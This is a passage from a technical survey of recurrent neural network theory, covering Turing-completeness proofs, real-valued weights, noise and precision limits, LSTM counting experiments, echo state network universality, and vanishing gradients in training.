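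Base 4 leaves gaps between the possible values. A stack with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1, so clipping can return exactly 0 or 1. In ordinary binary, numbers like 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed continuous function could reliably tell their first digits apart.

Minsky's construction for finite tables also works for the finite control, because clipping and thresholding give the same results on whole numbers. Letting the control choose which stack operation takes effect is harder. Multiplying each possible result by 0 or 1 would work, but these neurons can only add. Jordan Pollack had conjectured that a universal network needs multiplication. Siegelmann and Sontag avoid multiplication with the expression σ(x + c − 1), which, for any x between 0 and 1, equals x when the control signal c is 1 and 0 when c is 0. The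 network computes all four possible next stacks (unchanged, push 0, push 1 and pop), uses this expression to switch off three of them, and adds the results.

This takes four network steps per Turing machine step. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduced that to one with a more complicated design.

A single network can simulate every Turing machine, whereas the networks for automata had to grow with the machine. One network is enough because a universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as part of the input. Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network has 1,058 neurons and Siegelmann's has 886. By 1995, Piotr Indyk had reduced the number to 25.

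Networks this powerful also have the limits of Turing machines. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a given neuron will ever output 0, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The same question is decidable for threshold networks, because they have only finitely many states to check.

### What the proof assumes

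The proof needs activations whose precision grows with the computation. Each symbol on a stack takes one base-4 digit, or two bits, so a machine that has written a million symbols needs about two million bits spread over two neurons. Siegelmann notes that the weights can be simple fractions, with a numerator between −4 and 8 and a denominator of at most 4.

The network also needs extra steps after the input ends. In the *Recurrent Neural Networks* version of the proof, the network first loads the whole string onto a stack, then keeps running on a repeated end-of-string symbol. Its output stays at 0 until the simulated machine halts, then becomes 1 for "accept" or −1 for "reject". If the machine never halts, the network runs forever. If the number of extra steps is bounded by a power of the input length, such networks recognise exactly the languages in P, the class of problems that a Turing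 machine can solve within such a bound.

People don't normally run recurrent networks this way. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that in language processing a network takes one step per symbol and must answer right after the last symbol. Even with unlimited precision, the simulated machine could then use only as much tape as the input is long. This restricts it to the context-sensitive languages, a large class but far smaller than the class a Turing machine can recognise.

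### What real-valued weights add

Fractions have finite descriptions, so a Turing machine can in turn simulate any network whose weights are fractions. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, asked what happens if the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, with infinitely many digits and no rule for generating them. Siegelmann's thesis sets out how the languages a network can recognise depend on its weights:

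| Weights | No time limit | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | Regular languages | Regular languages |
| Fractions | All languages a Turing machine can decide | P |
| Real numbers | All languages | P/poly |

Integer weights give only regular languages because clipping then makes every activation exactly 0 or 1.

P/poly is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time when given an advice string. The advice can depend only on the length of the input, and it need not be computable. Its length must be bounded by a polynomial in the input length.

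Siegelmann shows that networks with real weights can solve every problem in P/poly by using an equivalent definition of the class, in which each input length has its own circuit of logic gates. She writes all the circuits one after another as the digits of a single weight. A network of about 1,000 neurons counts the length of the input, reads digits from the weight until it reaches the right circuit, and runs it. For the converse, she proves that the outcome of a T-step computation is determined by the leading digits of each weight, and that the number of digits needed is proportional to T. A circuit with those digits built in can therefore replace the network.

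The extra power comes entirely from the information in the weight. In *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) give the example of the halting problem in unary, where program n is written as a string of n 1s. No Turing machine can solve this problem, but it is in P/poly because one bit of advice for each input length can record whether the corresponding program halts. A network with these bits stored in a weight can look up the answer. They also show that weights limited to two values give the same power if they can change at every step, because the sequence of changes can hold the same uncomputable information.

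In *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cabessa and Strozecki (2023) specify how a network's computational power depends on the information stored in its weights. They describe an infinite hierarchy of complexity classes between P and P/poly, ordered by the amount of this information, which they measure by the length of the shortest program that generates the weights' digits. They state the result for echo state networks, but with recurrent weights chosen for the purpose instead of drawn at random.

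Siegelmann defends real-valued weights as a model of physical systems, where constants such as friction affect long-term behaviour even though nobody can measure them exactly. This argument doesn't help with training, because a training program on a digital computer produces weights with finitely many digits and so cannot produce the weight in her proof.

### Rounding and noise

Recurrent networks with a fixed number of bits per neuron can compute no more than finite automata, as *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) also proves. A stack stored as a single number soon runs out of room. Pushing 0s onto an empty stack gives 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328 and so on towards 1/3, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 0s. Beyond that, the number stops changing, so a stack of 20 0s is stored as the same number as a stack of 50.

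Noise does more damage than rounding because it changes from step to step, so the designer cannot correct for it in advance. In the stack construction, each pop multiplies any error in q by four. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, which is larger than the gap between the values of q for stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top. The automaton networks of Omlin and Giles shrink small errors at every step. A stack stored in one number cannot do this, because recovering a symbol from the low digits requires magnifying them, along with any error they contain.

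This also suggests why training would struggle to find such a solution. Slightly wrong weights act much like noise, so a deep stack would not work at all until the weights were almost exactly right. Weiss and colleagues think backpropagation is unlikely to find such constructions, though they did not test this.

Mike Casey (1996) and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen (1998) proved that recurrent networks with noisy activations are at most as powerful as finite automata. The activations are bounded, and the network can reliably distinguish two states only if they are some minimum distance apart, so it can have only finitely many distinguishable states.

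Maass and Sontag showed in 1999 that networks with some kinds of noise cannot recognize even some simple regular languages. Their result covers Gaussian noise, which is usually small but can occasionally be of any size. Such networks can recognize only definite languages, in which the last few symbols, up to some fixed number, decide whether a string belongs. Parity and the set of strings that begin with 0 are not definite languages. Cabessa and Siegelmann report that networks with changing weights are also limited to regular or definite languages, depending on the noise.

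Suppose, for example, that a network is computing parity and noise flips its stored answer with a probability of one in a thousand at each step. The network is then right 91 per cent of the time after 100 symbols, 57 per cent after 1,000, and about 50 per cent, which is chance, after 5,000. Making flips rarer delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. A definite language avoids the decline only because old errors stop affecting the answer.

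The theorem is about strings of unlimited length, however, so it matters less in practice than it might seem. If the states for "even" and "odd" are far enough apart that only noise of more than ten standard deviations can cause a flip, the chance of a flip at any step is below one in 10^22. Noise with a strict upper limit need not cause any flips, provided the network corrects its state at each step. Enough separation between the states therefore solves the problem for regular languages at any length that matters in practice. It can't do the same for deep stacks, because storing more symbols in a number of limited range forces the values closer together.

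### Counting

A counter is a kind of memory between a finite automaton's fixed set of states and a full tape. Counting to a million takes 20 bits, while a stack of a million symbols takes two million bits. Weiss and colleagues asked which networks can count when they take one step per symbol and have limited precision.

An LSTM can. It carries a memory cell c, which it updates by the rule

c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t g_t

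The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change g between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, the cell goes up by one when g is 1 and down by one when g is −1. With f at 1 and i at 0, it keeps its value. Weiss and colleagues expect these settings to be fairly easy to reach and maintain because they are at the ends of their ranges. A simple network of rectified linear units can also count, using one neuron for the a's, another for the b's, and a readout that compares them.

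The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a popular simplification of the LSTM, cannot count without limit. Its update is

h_t = z_t h_(t-1) + (1 − z_t) g_t

This is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range. The state of a simple tanh network is confined to the same range. Both networks can count up to some bound by taking small steps, but a higher bound requires fitting more values into the same interval.

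Weiss and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and rectified linear networks are at least as powerful as a finite automaton with several counters that it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. Such a machine can recognise a^n b^n (n a's followed by n b's) and a^n b^n c^n, but not palindromes, which require remembering the order of the symbols.

Their result on counting holds if "finite precision" means precision that may grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length. With a fixed number of bits, the networks could recognize only regular languages. An LSTM's counter in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, stops at 2^24, or about 16.8 million, because adding 1 no longer changes the number.

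Weiss and colleagues then tested whether training finds the counters. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with one layer of ten units on a^n b^n with n up to 100, and on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50, until the networks made no errors on held-out examples. They also built test sets of 1,000 strings in which each count was off by at most two, with n up to 200 for the first language and 150 for the second.

| Language | Network | Correct up to n = | Rejects valid strings above n = | Accuracy on test set |
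|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | LSTM | 256 | 256 | 100% |
| a^n b^n | GRU | 38 | 198 | 87.0% |
| a^n b^n c^n | LSTM | 100 | 120 | 98.6% |
| a^n b^n c^n | GRU | 8 | 63 | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTMs' memory cells showed particular units rising steadily during the a's and falling during the b's, so training had found approximately the mechanism in the theory. The gates stopped slightly short of 1, so a unit might go up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b, which would put the count off by a whole unit after 100 pairs. The LSTM therefore also failed to learn an exact solution, though it broke down only on much longer strings than the GRU did.

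The theorem does not fully explain the GRU's failure. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many starting at n = 39, well inside the training range. The strings with n up to 100 form a finite set, so a finite automaton can recognise them, and so can a large enough GRU. Either the GRU's ten units were too few, or training failed to find a solution that existed.

The training data probably contributed. Weiss and colleagues made the invalid strings by drawing the counts independently, so if the draws were uniform, only about one invalid string in a hundred had exactly one b too many. A network could do very well on such data without learning to tell 39 from 40. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce a counter in an LSTM, but it is small by later standards and gives no success rate over repeated runs, so it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

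### Memory outside the neurons

Another way to avoid unlimited precision is to let the memory grow, as Stephen Chung and Hava Siegelmann did in 2021. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) lists networks with a growing memory module among those that can simulate any Turing machine even though each neuron has bounded precision. The network then stores the tape in many ordinary cells instead of in the digits of one number, so reading an old symbol no longer magnifies errors.

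The memory has to grow without limit for this to work. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) notes that the neural Turing machine, a network with an external memory, is only a finite automaton at finite precision because its tape has a fixed size. The paper also proves that recurrent networks with one kind of growing stack can recognise all context-free languages, which include nested brackets and palindromes.

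### The arithmetic as part of the model

*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* argues that proofs should not treat a computer's arithmetic as real arithmetic with a small error, as most do, because rounding changes the rules of arithmetic as well as its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 is 0, while 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) is 1. A proof that regroups a sum may therefore fail on a real computer. According to the paper, Siegelmann and Sontag's construction cannot even recognise all regular languages when carried out in floating-point arithmetic.

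The paper instead fixes the arithmetic first, including the rounding and the order of operations. Each input symbol then defines a map from the network's finite set of states to itself, and reading a string means applying these maps in turn. The maps that strings can produce form a finite algebraic structure called a monoid. Every regular language has its own smallest monoid, and a network can recognise the language only if discarding some maps in the network's monoid and merging others can produce the language's monoid. For parity, the smallest monoid has two elements, "leave the state alone" and "swap the two states".

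Whether a network can compute parity can depend on its number format. Some linear recurrent networks update a state by multiplying it by a non-negative number and adding a constant. In floating-point arithmetic, neither this update nor rounding reverses the order of two values, so the update cannot swap them. Unsigned integers, however, wrap around. With eight bits, adding 128 to 0 gives 128, and adding 128 again gives 256, which wraps back to 0. Adding 128 for every 1 in the string therefore computes parity. The paper proves in general that stacks of such layers cannot compute parity in floating-point arithmetic but can with unsigned integers.

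Clipping can also turn a linear update into a nonlinear one. Suppose the hardware limits every intermediate result to the range from −100 to 100, and the network subtracts 100 from a number and then adds 100 back. Starting from 30, it gets −70 and then 30 again. Starting from −30, it should get −130, but the hardware limits this to −100, so adding 100 gives 0. Together, the two steps compute the rectified linear function. A network whose equations are linear can therefore simulate any finite automaton if its operations are carried out in the right order.

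The paper states that it makes no claims about whether gradient-based training could find suitable weights.

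## Approximating dynamical systems with recurrent networks and reservoirs

The constructions above exactly simulate automata and Turing machines, which read symbols. A pendulum or a stream of sensor readings varies continuously, so the theorems for such systems guarantee only an approximation, within any chosen error ε. A dynamical system has a state s, an update rule s_t = g(s_(t-1), z_t), where z_t is the latest input, and an output that depends on the state.

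How long an approximation stays good depends on how its errors accumulate. Suppose the network's version of g is off by at most δ at each step, and g can stretch the distance between two nearby states by a factor of up to L. After T steps, the error can reach δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)). If L is 2 and δ is one in a million, the error can reach about 1 after 20 steps. If L is 0.9, the error stays below 10δ however long the network runs.

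### Trained networks over a finite time

Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura proved the best-known early theorem in 1993, for networks that run in continuous time without input. For any smooth differential equation, any closed and bounded region of starting states, any finite time span and any error ε > 0, there is a network in which the states of some of the neurons stay within ε of the system's path for the whole span. Anton Maximilian Schäfer and Hans Georg Zimmermann proved a counterpart in 2006 for networks that run in discrete steps and receive inputs.

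Both theorems build on the universal approximation theorem for feedforward networks, according to which one hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The recurrent network approximates the update rule in this way and applies the approximation at every step. The region has to be bounded because the approximation may be arbitrarily bad outside it, and the time has to be finite because the errors may double at every step.

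These theorems guarantee a network only for a time span fixed in advance, so a longer span may need a different and larger network. For parity, this guarantee is much weaker than that of Minsky's construction, which uses the same four neurons for strings of every length.

### Echo states and fading memory

Theorists get approximation guarantees for unlimited time by restricting the target to systems in which the influence of old inputs fades. They describe the target as a filter, a rule that turns an input sequence into an output sequence. The filter must be causal, so that the output at time t depends only on inputs up to t, and time-invariant, so that the same rule applies at every t. The inputs are bounded and extend infinitely far into the past.

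*Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) defines the echo state property for a reservoir with the update x_t = F(x_(t-1), z_t). The reservoir has the property if, for every input sequence, exactly one sequence of states satisfies the update at all times. If more than one did, the state would depend on something other than the input.

A single neuron with the update x_t = tanh(a x_(t-1) + z_t) shows how the echo state property can fail. With a = 0.5 and an input that is always zero, the only solution is x = 0 at all times. With a = 2, the neuron can also stay at 0.957 forever, or at −0.957. Omlin and Giles used two stable levels of this kind to store an automaton's state. The strong feedback that preserves a state indefinitely therefore also destroys the echo state property.

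Fading memory is a form of continuity. Choose weights w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on that decrease to zero, and let the distance between two input histories z and s be the largest value of

w_j |z_(t-j) − s_(t-j)|

over all delays j (strictly, the smallest number that none of these values exceeds). Differences in the distant past then count for very little. A filter has fading memory if, for every history z and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any history within δ of z gives an output within ε of the output for z.

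Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that, for bounded inputs, whether a system has fading memory does not depend on the weighting sequence used to define it. Fading memory therefore does not determine how quickly a system forgets. It does guarantee that for every ε > 0 there is a K, possibly in the millions, such that inputs more than K steps old change the output by less than ε.

A reservoir has both properties if its update is a contraction, meaning that when any two states receive the same input, the distance between them shrinks to at most r times its previous value, for some fixed r < 1. A tanh network meets this condition if its recurrence matrix U shortens every vector. Grigoryeva and Ortega note that this condition is far stricter than necessary, and Singh and colleagues still list the conditions for the echo state property as not fully resolved.

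### One reservoir for each target

Grigoryeva and Ortega's main theorem is that echo state networks can approximate every causal, time-invariant filter with fading memory. For every such filter and every ε > 0, some network's output stays within ε of the filter's output for all bounded input sequences and at all times.

The proof starts from an earlier theorem of theirs, which approximates the filter with a system of the form

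x_t = p(z_t) x_(t-1) + q(z_t)

Here p and q are polynomials in the input, with matrix and vector coefficients respectively, and both are small enough to make the update a contraction. A feedforward network with one hidden layer, E f(Gx + Vz + b), then approximates this update to within δ. Because the update contracts by a factor r, the errors add up to at most δ/(1 − r), so δ = (1 − r)ε keeps the state error within ε at all times. For example, with r = 0.9, an update accurate to 0.001 keeps the state error within 0.01. Taking the hidden layer's activations as the new state gives an echo state network with the recurrence matrix GE.

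This proof does not establish whether the approximating network itself has the echo state property. The feedforward network matches the values of a contraction but not necessarily its slopes, so it may not be a contraction. The theorem's bound still holds for every state sequence the network can follow, so any two such sequences give outputs at most 2ε apart, but the hidden state may always depend on its initial value.

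Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, fixed this with a different construction. They first replace the filter with a function of the last K + 1 inputs, then that function with a feedforward network. Each replacement adds an error of at most ε/3. To supply the older inputs, they build a delay line out of neurons. Each block of neurons approximately copies the value it receives and passes it to the next block one step later, and the copying errors add at most the remaining ε/3. With K = 2, the final block combines the current input with copies of the previous two.

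Connections in this network run only forward along the line, so the starting state has no effect after K + 1 steps. The network therefore has the echo state property and fading memory if its activation function is bounded, is not constant, and has a bounded slope.

The theorem also requires little recurrence, because the constructed network is a feedforward network applied to a sliding window, with recurrent connections that only store the window's contents.

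### Does a random reservoir work?

Both theorems show that every target filter can be approximated by some reservoir, which may depend on the target. In practice, people generate a random reservoir first and then use it to approximate the target. That this works with high probability is a separate claim, and Grigoryeva and Ortega point out that their theorem doesn't fully explain it.

Later descriptions of the universality theorem sometimes blur whether the same network works for every target. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) restates the theorem and describes it as showing that a "single" finite echo state network with a suitable readout can approximate any fading-memory system. This is true if the network can be chosen to suit each target and error tolerance, but not if one network has to serve every target.

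Linear readouts from N neurons span at most N dimensions, so they cannot exactly reproduce more than N uncorrelated signals. Suppose the inputs are independent random signs, +1 or −1, and the M targets are the current input and the M − 1 inputs before it. These targets are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error, averaged over the targets, is at least 1 − N/M. With 100 neurons and 200 targets, the error is at least 0.5, while always outputting zero gives an error of 1.

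In *Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems*, Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) prove a theorem about a random reservoir that holds the last T + 1 inputs in a delay line, from which N rectified linear neurons receive their input. They draw each neuron's weights uniformly from a ball of radius R and its offset uniformly from an interval, without using any knowledge of the target. Since a rectified linear neuron cannot output a negative number, the network contains two copies of everything, with opposite signs. If each input has d numbers, the network has 2(N + d(T + 1)) neurons in total.

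For a sufficiently regular target, some readout achieves a root-mean-square error, averaged over the inputs and the random weights, of at most the sum of three terms:

- √C/√N, the error from using a finite number of random neurons, where C depends on the target, T and R but not on N.
- The total strength of the target's frequency components above R, which the random neurons do not cover.
- A bound on the effect of inputs more than T steps old.

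With T and R fixed, halving the first term requires four times as many random neurons, so reducing it to ε requires C/ε² neurons. Reducing the total error usually also requires a larger T and R, which increase C.

How fast the number of neurons then grows depends on the smoothness of the target and on q = d(T + 1), the number of values in the window. For a target with k square-integrable derivatives, where k exceeds q/2 + 1, Gonon and colleagues show that the first two terms together shrink like N^(−1/α), with α just above

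2 + (q + 1)/(k − q/2)

For a window of ten values and k = 7, the smallest value the theorem allows, α is about 7.5, and halving the error takes about 180 times as many random neurons. With k = 16, α is about 3, and halving the error takes about eight times as many. Gonon and colleagues cite results for ordinary feedforward networks, whose weights can all be chosen freely, that give an error of order N^(−k/q), so halving the error takes only 2.7 times as many neurons for k = 7 and 1.5 times as many for k = 16.

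The random network needs more neurons, but its training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The better rate for free weights assumes that training finds the right weights, and Gonon and colleagues note that a rigorous error analysis of gradient descent is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Their comparison is a rare theoretical result that quantifies both sides of the tradeoff between what a network can represent and what it can learn.

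The theorem also gives a guarantee for a single draw. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean, the error exceeds the bound divided by √δ with probability at most δ. With 95 per cent confidence, the error is therefore at most about 4.5 times the bound. The guarantee applies to each target separately, and the required N, T and R still depend on the target and the error.

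Gonon and colleagues present their result as the first mathematical explanation of why random echo state networks succeed, but the network it covers is only a close relative of the typical reservoir. In their network, only the neurons that read the delay line are random, and the delay line itself is fixed. A typical reservoir has random connections throughout and no separate delay line. Gonon and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of reservoir would need other proofs.

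The existence of a good readout also does not determine how much data is needed to find one. *Risk bounds for reservoir computing* (2019), by the same three mathematicians, addresses this question by bounding the error of random echo state networks on new data, with high probability over the random draw.

### Reconstructing a system from one measurement

Reservoirs are widely used to predict chaotic systems from partial measurements, such as one of the three variables of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection. Hart, Hook and Dawes (2019) study when the reservoir's state captures the full state of the system it observes, in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*.

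Hart and colleagues assume that the system is deterministic and invertible, that its possible states form a smooth, bounded space of m dimensions, and that the reservoir receives one number per step. If the reservoir contracts strongly enough compared with the system, its state settles onto a smooth function of the system's current state, whatever state the reservoir started in. They call this function the Echo State Map.

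The map is useful for prediction if it is an embedding, meaning that different system states give different reservoir states and the map preserves the smooth structure of the space. A 1981 theorem by Floris Takens makes an embedding plausible. It shows that, for typical m-dimensional systems and typical measurements, 2m + 1 successive measurements are enough to identify the system's state. Hart and colleagues conjecture that a reservoir with more than 2m neurons almost always gives an embedding, so seven neurons would almost always be enough for a three-dimensional system.

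They prove only that the combinations of reservoir weights and measurement function that give an embedding form a nonempty open set. A random draw therefore succeeds with positive probability, but that probability could be tiny. To show that success is nearly certain, they would have to show that such combinations exist arbitrarily close to every other combination, which they describe as "no easy task".

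They also prove that a large enough random network with a special structure has a linear readout that predicts the next measurement as accurately as desired. After training, the network can run on its own predictions instead of real measurements. It then reproduces the observed system's qualitative behaviour, up to a continuous change of coordinates, if small changes to the system's rule would not alter that behaviour.

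These theorems don't require long memory because the state can be determined from a few recent measurements. In the parity task, by contrast, the state can't be determined from a run of 0s, however long.

### Parity lacks fading memory

Reservoirs with fading memory cannot emulate every finite automaton, contrary to one loose summary of the universality theorems. Parity is a counterexample. The distance between a history of all 0s and one whose only 1 arrived k steps ago is w_k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. But the number of 1s is even in the first history and odd in the second, so the correct outputs are 0 and 1, which differ by 1 for every k. No δ is therefore small enough for ε = 1/2, so parity lacks fading memory.

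If a reservoir has fading memory, then whatever its size, its outputs for these two histories become almost equal as k grows, so at least one of them is wrong by nearly 1/2 or more. Its worst-case error is therefore at least 1/2, which is no better than always answering 1/2.

The parity automaton also lacks the echo state property. If the input extends infinitely into the past, two state sequences satisfy the transition table, and they have opposite states at every step.

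Only a small class of automata has fading memory. For each of these automata, there is some K such that inputs before the last K symbols change the output by less than 1. Since the output is either 0 or 1, those earlier inputs don't change it at all. The last K symbols therefore decide the answer, so these automata recognise only definite languages, as do the networks with Gaussian noise.

The loose statement holds if "reservoir" means any recurrent network with fixed recurrent weights and a trained readout. Minsky's network then counts as a reservoir for its automaton, but its designer wrote the whole transition table into the recurrent weights.

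Gonon and colleagues also prove a result that does not require fading memory. It covers any filter whose output has a finite mean square, but it bounds the average error over a given distribution of inputs instead of the worst-case error. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of strings have at most 50 symbols, and that each string is preceded by an endless run of 0s. A large enough random reservoir can then get parity nearly right on average by covering a window of 50 symbols, because its failures on longer strings add little to the average error. This solution is only approximate, and it quickly becomes impractical as the window gets longer, because the constant C in their bound grows exponentially with the window's length when the target is parity.

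### Feeding the answer back

A reservoir can keep a state indefinitely if its trained output becomes part of its next input. In the simplest version, which Gonon and colleagues also analyse, the previous output y_(t-1) is the only thing that the network carries forward:

x_t = f(A y_(t-1) + V z_t + b), y_t = W x_t

A, V and b are random, and training sets only W.

Parity then needs very few neurons. W has to produce the right new answer for each of the four combinations of previous answer and new symbol, which gives four linear equations. With four tanh neurons whose weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, these equations have a solution with probability one. If the output starts at 0, the network is correct for inputs of every length, by the same induction as for Minsky's network.

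This induction assumes exact arithmetic. Choosing W so that the slope of y_t with respect to y_(t-1) is also zero at each of the four combinations makes the network correct small errors. This adds four equations, so eight random neurons are enough. The solution may have large weights, and then the network corrects only very small errors.

The same argument works for any automaton with m states and k symbols if the output represents each state by a different number. It takes mk random neurons without the error correction, the same number as Minsky's construction, and 2mk with it. Another readout can turn the state into a yes-or-no answer. So random reservoirs with suitable output feedback can emulate any finite automaton. The limits on fading-memory reservoirs no longer apply because the feedback makes the trained weights part of the recurrence.

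For systems with continuous states, Gonon and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can approximate any target with a sufficiently smooth update rule. The error shrinks like 1/√N, and N is the only quantity to choose. Their networks start from a given output a finite number of steps in the past, so the longer memory again comes with a time limit. Training also becomes harder, because changing W changes the later inputs to the reservoir.

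Wolfgang Maass, Prashant Joshi and Eduardo Sontag proved a more general theorem in 2007 about models of brain circuits. Without feedback, the circuits can do only computations for which a fading memory is enough. Feedback from suitable readouts lets them carry out any digital or analogue computation on inputs that change over time, provided there is no noise. Noise reduces this power, but circuits with feedback can still do many tasks that need a lasting memory.

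Jason Kim and Dani Bassett showed in 2023 how to calculate such readouts without training data. They expanded the reservoir's response as a series in its inputs, using the known random weights, and then solved for the readout that produces the desired function. They programmed logic circuits and a playable game of Pong into reservoirs by feeding the outputs back in. The designer has to know the target machine in advance, as in Minsky's construction.

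## What theory says about gradient descent finding the solution

The constructions in the earlier sections set suitable weights by hand. Gradient descent has to find such weights by following the slope of the loss. For long sequences, and for some tasks, the slope contains very little information about where they are.

### Gradients through time

In the simple recurrent network, h_t = f(U h_(t-1) + V x_t + b), a small change in one hidden state reaches the next after multiplication by the matrix

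J_t = D_t U

where D_t is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of f at step t. This matrix is the Jacobian of the step. A small change at step k therefore reaches a later step T after multiplication by the whole product

J_T J_(T-1) … J_(k+1)

In a recurrent network, the gradient of the loss at step T with respect to the weights is a sum with one term for each step k up to T. Each term multiplies the direct effect of the weights on the hidden state h_k, the effect of h_k on h_T, and the effect of h_T on the loss. The effect of h_k on h_T is itself the product of the Jacobians of the state updates between steps k and T.

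With a single neuron, the Jacobians are ordinary numbers. If each is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the first symbol contributes almost nothing to the gradient. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If each is 1.1, the product is about 13,800, and the gradient explodes.

In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) derive conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients. Suppose the recurrent weight matrix U lengthens no vector by more than a factor s, and the slope of the activation function f never exceeds γ. Each Jacobian then lengthens a vector by at most a factor γs, so if γs is below 1, the contributions of early steps to the gradient vanish exponentially. For tanh, γ is 1, so the condition becomes s < 1, which also makes a reservoir a contraction. A tanh network that meets this condition therefore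 has the echo state property, fading memory and vanishing gradients. For the logistic sigmoid, γ is 1/4, so the gradient passed back through a neuron with a recurrent weight of 1 shrinks by at least three quarters at every step.

The total gradient need not be small when this happens. If each step back in time multiplies a term by 0.9 and the terms are otherwise equal, the latest 20 steps supply 88 per cent of the total in a long sequence. Training then adjusts the weights mostly to suit recent symbols, which in parity are useless without the earlier ones.

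### Robust memory erases the gradient

Better starting weights do not remove the problem. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that gradients must vanish in a network that stores information robustly, in stable states that attract nearby states.

The tanh neuron from the previous section, x_t = tanh(2x_(t-1) + z_t), shows why. With no input it can stay at 0.957 or −0.957, so it can store one bit. The slope of its update at either level is about 0.17, so an error of 0.01 in the stored value shrinks to about 0.0017 after one step and 0.0003 after two. This makes the memory resistant to noise. But the gradient is multiplied by the same slope at every step, so a term from ten steps earlier is scaled by 0.17^10, or about 0.00000002. Near zero, midway between the two levels, the slope is close to 2, so gradients don't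 vanish, but errors roughly double at every step.

Bengio and colleagues call a state robustly latched if it stays in the region around an attractor where the update contracts. They prove that the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the state at time 0 then tends to zero as t grows. Outside that region, uncertainty about the state grows exponentially and noise can push the network into the wrong state. They extend the argument to networks that imitate a finite automaton by jumping between attractors, because the update still contracts near each one.

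Flipping an early symbol in parity greatly changes the final state, but the gradient does not reflect this because it measures only the effect of infinitesimal changes. A small change to the stored value dies out, whereas one large enough to move the state to the other level lasts forever. Some change to the weights might produce the right jump, but the slope at the current weights contains no information about it.

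Bengio and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny networks. In the simplest task, one neuron had to remember a bit set by the first three inputs while noise followed. Backpropagation became unlikely to succeed when the noise was strong, the initial recurrent weight was small or the sequence was long. They also trained a network with two neurons and seven adjustable weights to compute parity, and gave it the right answer only at the end of each string. Only two of the six search methods they compared could solve this task. One was simulated annealing, a slow global search that sometimes accepts worse weights. The other used threshold neurons and passed discrete error signals backwards. Since these searches succeeded, the network could represent parity, and standard backpropagation failed to find the weights.

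They also found that when training started with short sequences, the weights quickly settled in the right region for both the memory task and parity. The dilemma therefore limits what gradient descent can learn from long sequences alone, but it doesn't rule out learning a solution from short ones and applying it to long ones.

An LSTM avoids the shrinking factor in a different way. When its forget gate is 1, its memory cell carries the old value forward unchanged, so the factor per step is 1 and the gradient doesn't shrink. The cell also carries errors forward, so the counters that Weiss and colleagues found in trained LSTMs drifted because nothing corrected a slightly wrong count to a whole number.

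Pascanu and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for changes in the size of the error signal as it travels backwards. They tested it on a task in which the network had to report, at the end of a long stream, the order of two symbols, one placed near the start and one near the middle. Ordinary gradient descent failed on sequences longer than about 20 steps. With the penalty and a limit on the size of the gradient, it succeeded in every run on sequences of up to 200 steps. The trained networks could also handle sequences up to twice as long as those in training.

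Training can remain difficult even when the gradient stays at a reasonable size. *Recurrent Neural Networks: Vanishing and Exploding Gradients Are Not the End of the Story* (2024) shows that a network with a longer memory becomes more sensitive to its weights, even when gradients do not explode. The simplest case is x_t = λx_(t-1) + z_t. If the input z_t is always 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − λ). Raising λ by 0.001 changes that state by 1 per cent if λ was 0.9, but by 11 per cent if it was 0.99. The paper finds that giving each entry of the state its own multiplier and choosing the parameters carefully reduces the problem. This partly explains the success of state-space models, which are linear recurrent networks.

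The practical importance of vanishing gradients is less settled than their reputation suggests. *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies* describes an experiment with more than 40,000 recurrent networks that gives evidence against the common belief that networks learn long-term dependencies poorly if their gradients vanish or explode during training. This does not contradict the theorem of Bengio and colleagues, which concerns states held near attractors, but it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to which training runs will fail.

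### Sudden changes during training

Small changes to the weights during training usually change the network's long-run behaviour only slightly. At some weights, called bifurcations, the behaviour changes abruptly because a stable state appears, disappears or stops being stable. The tanh neuron has a bifurcation at a recurrent weight of 1. Below that weight the neuron always returns to zero, and above it the neuron has two stable levels.

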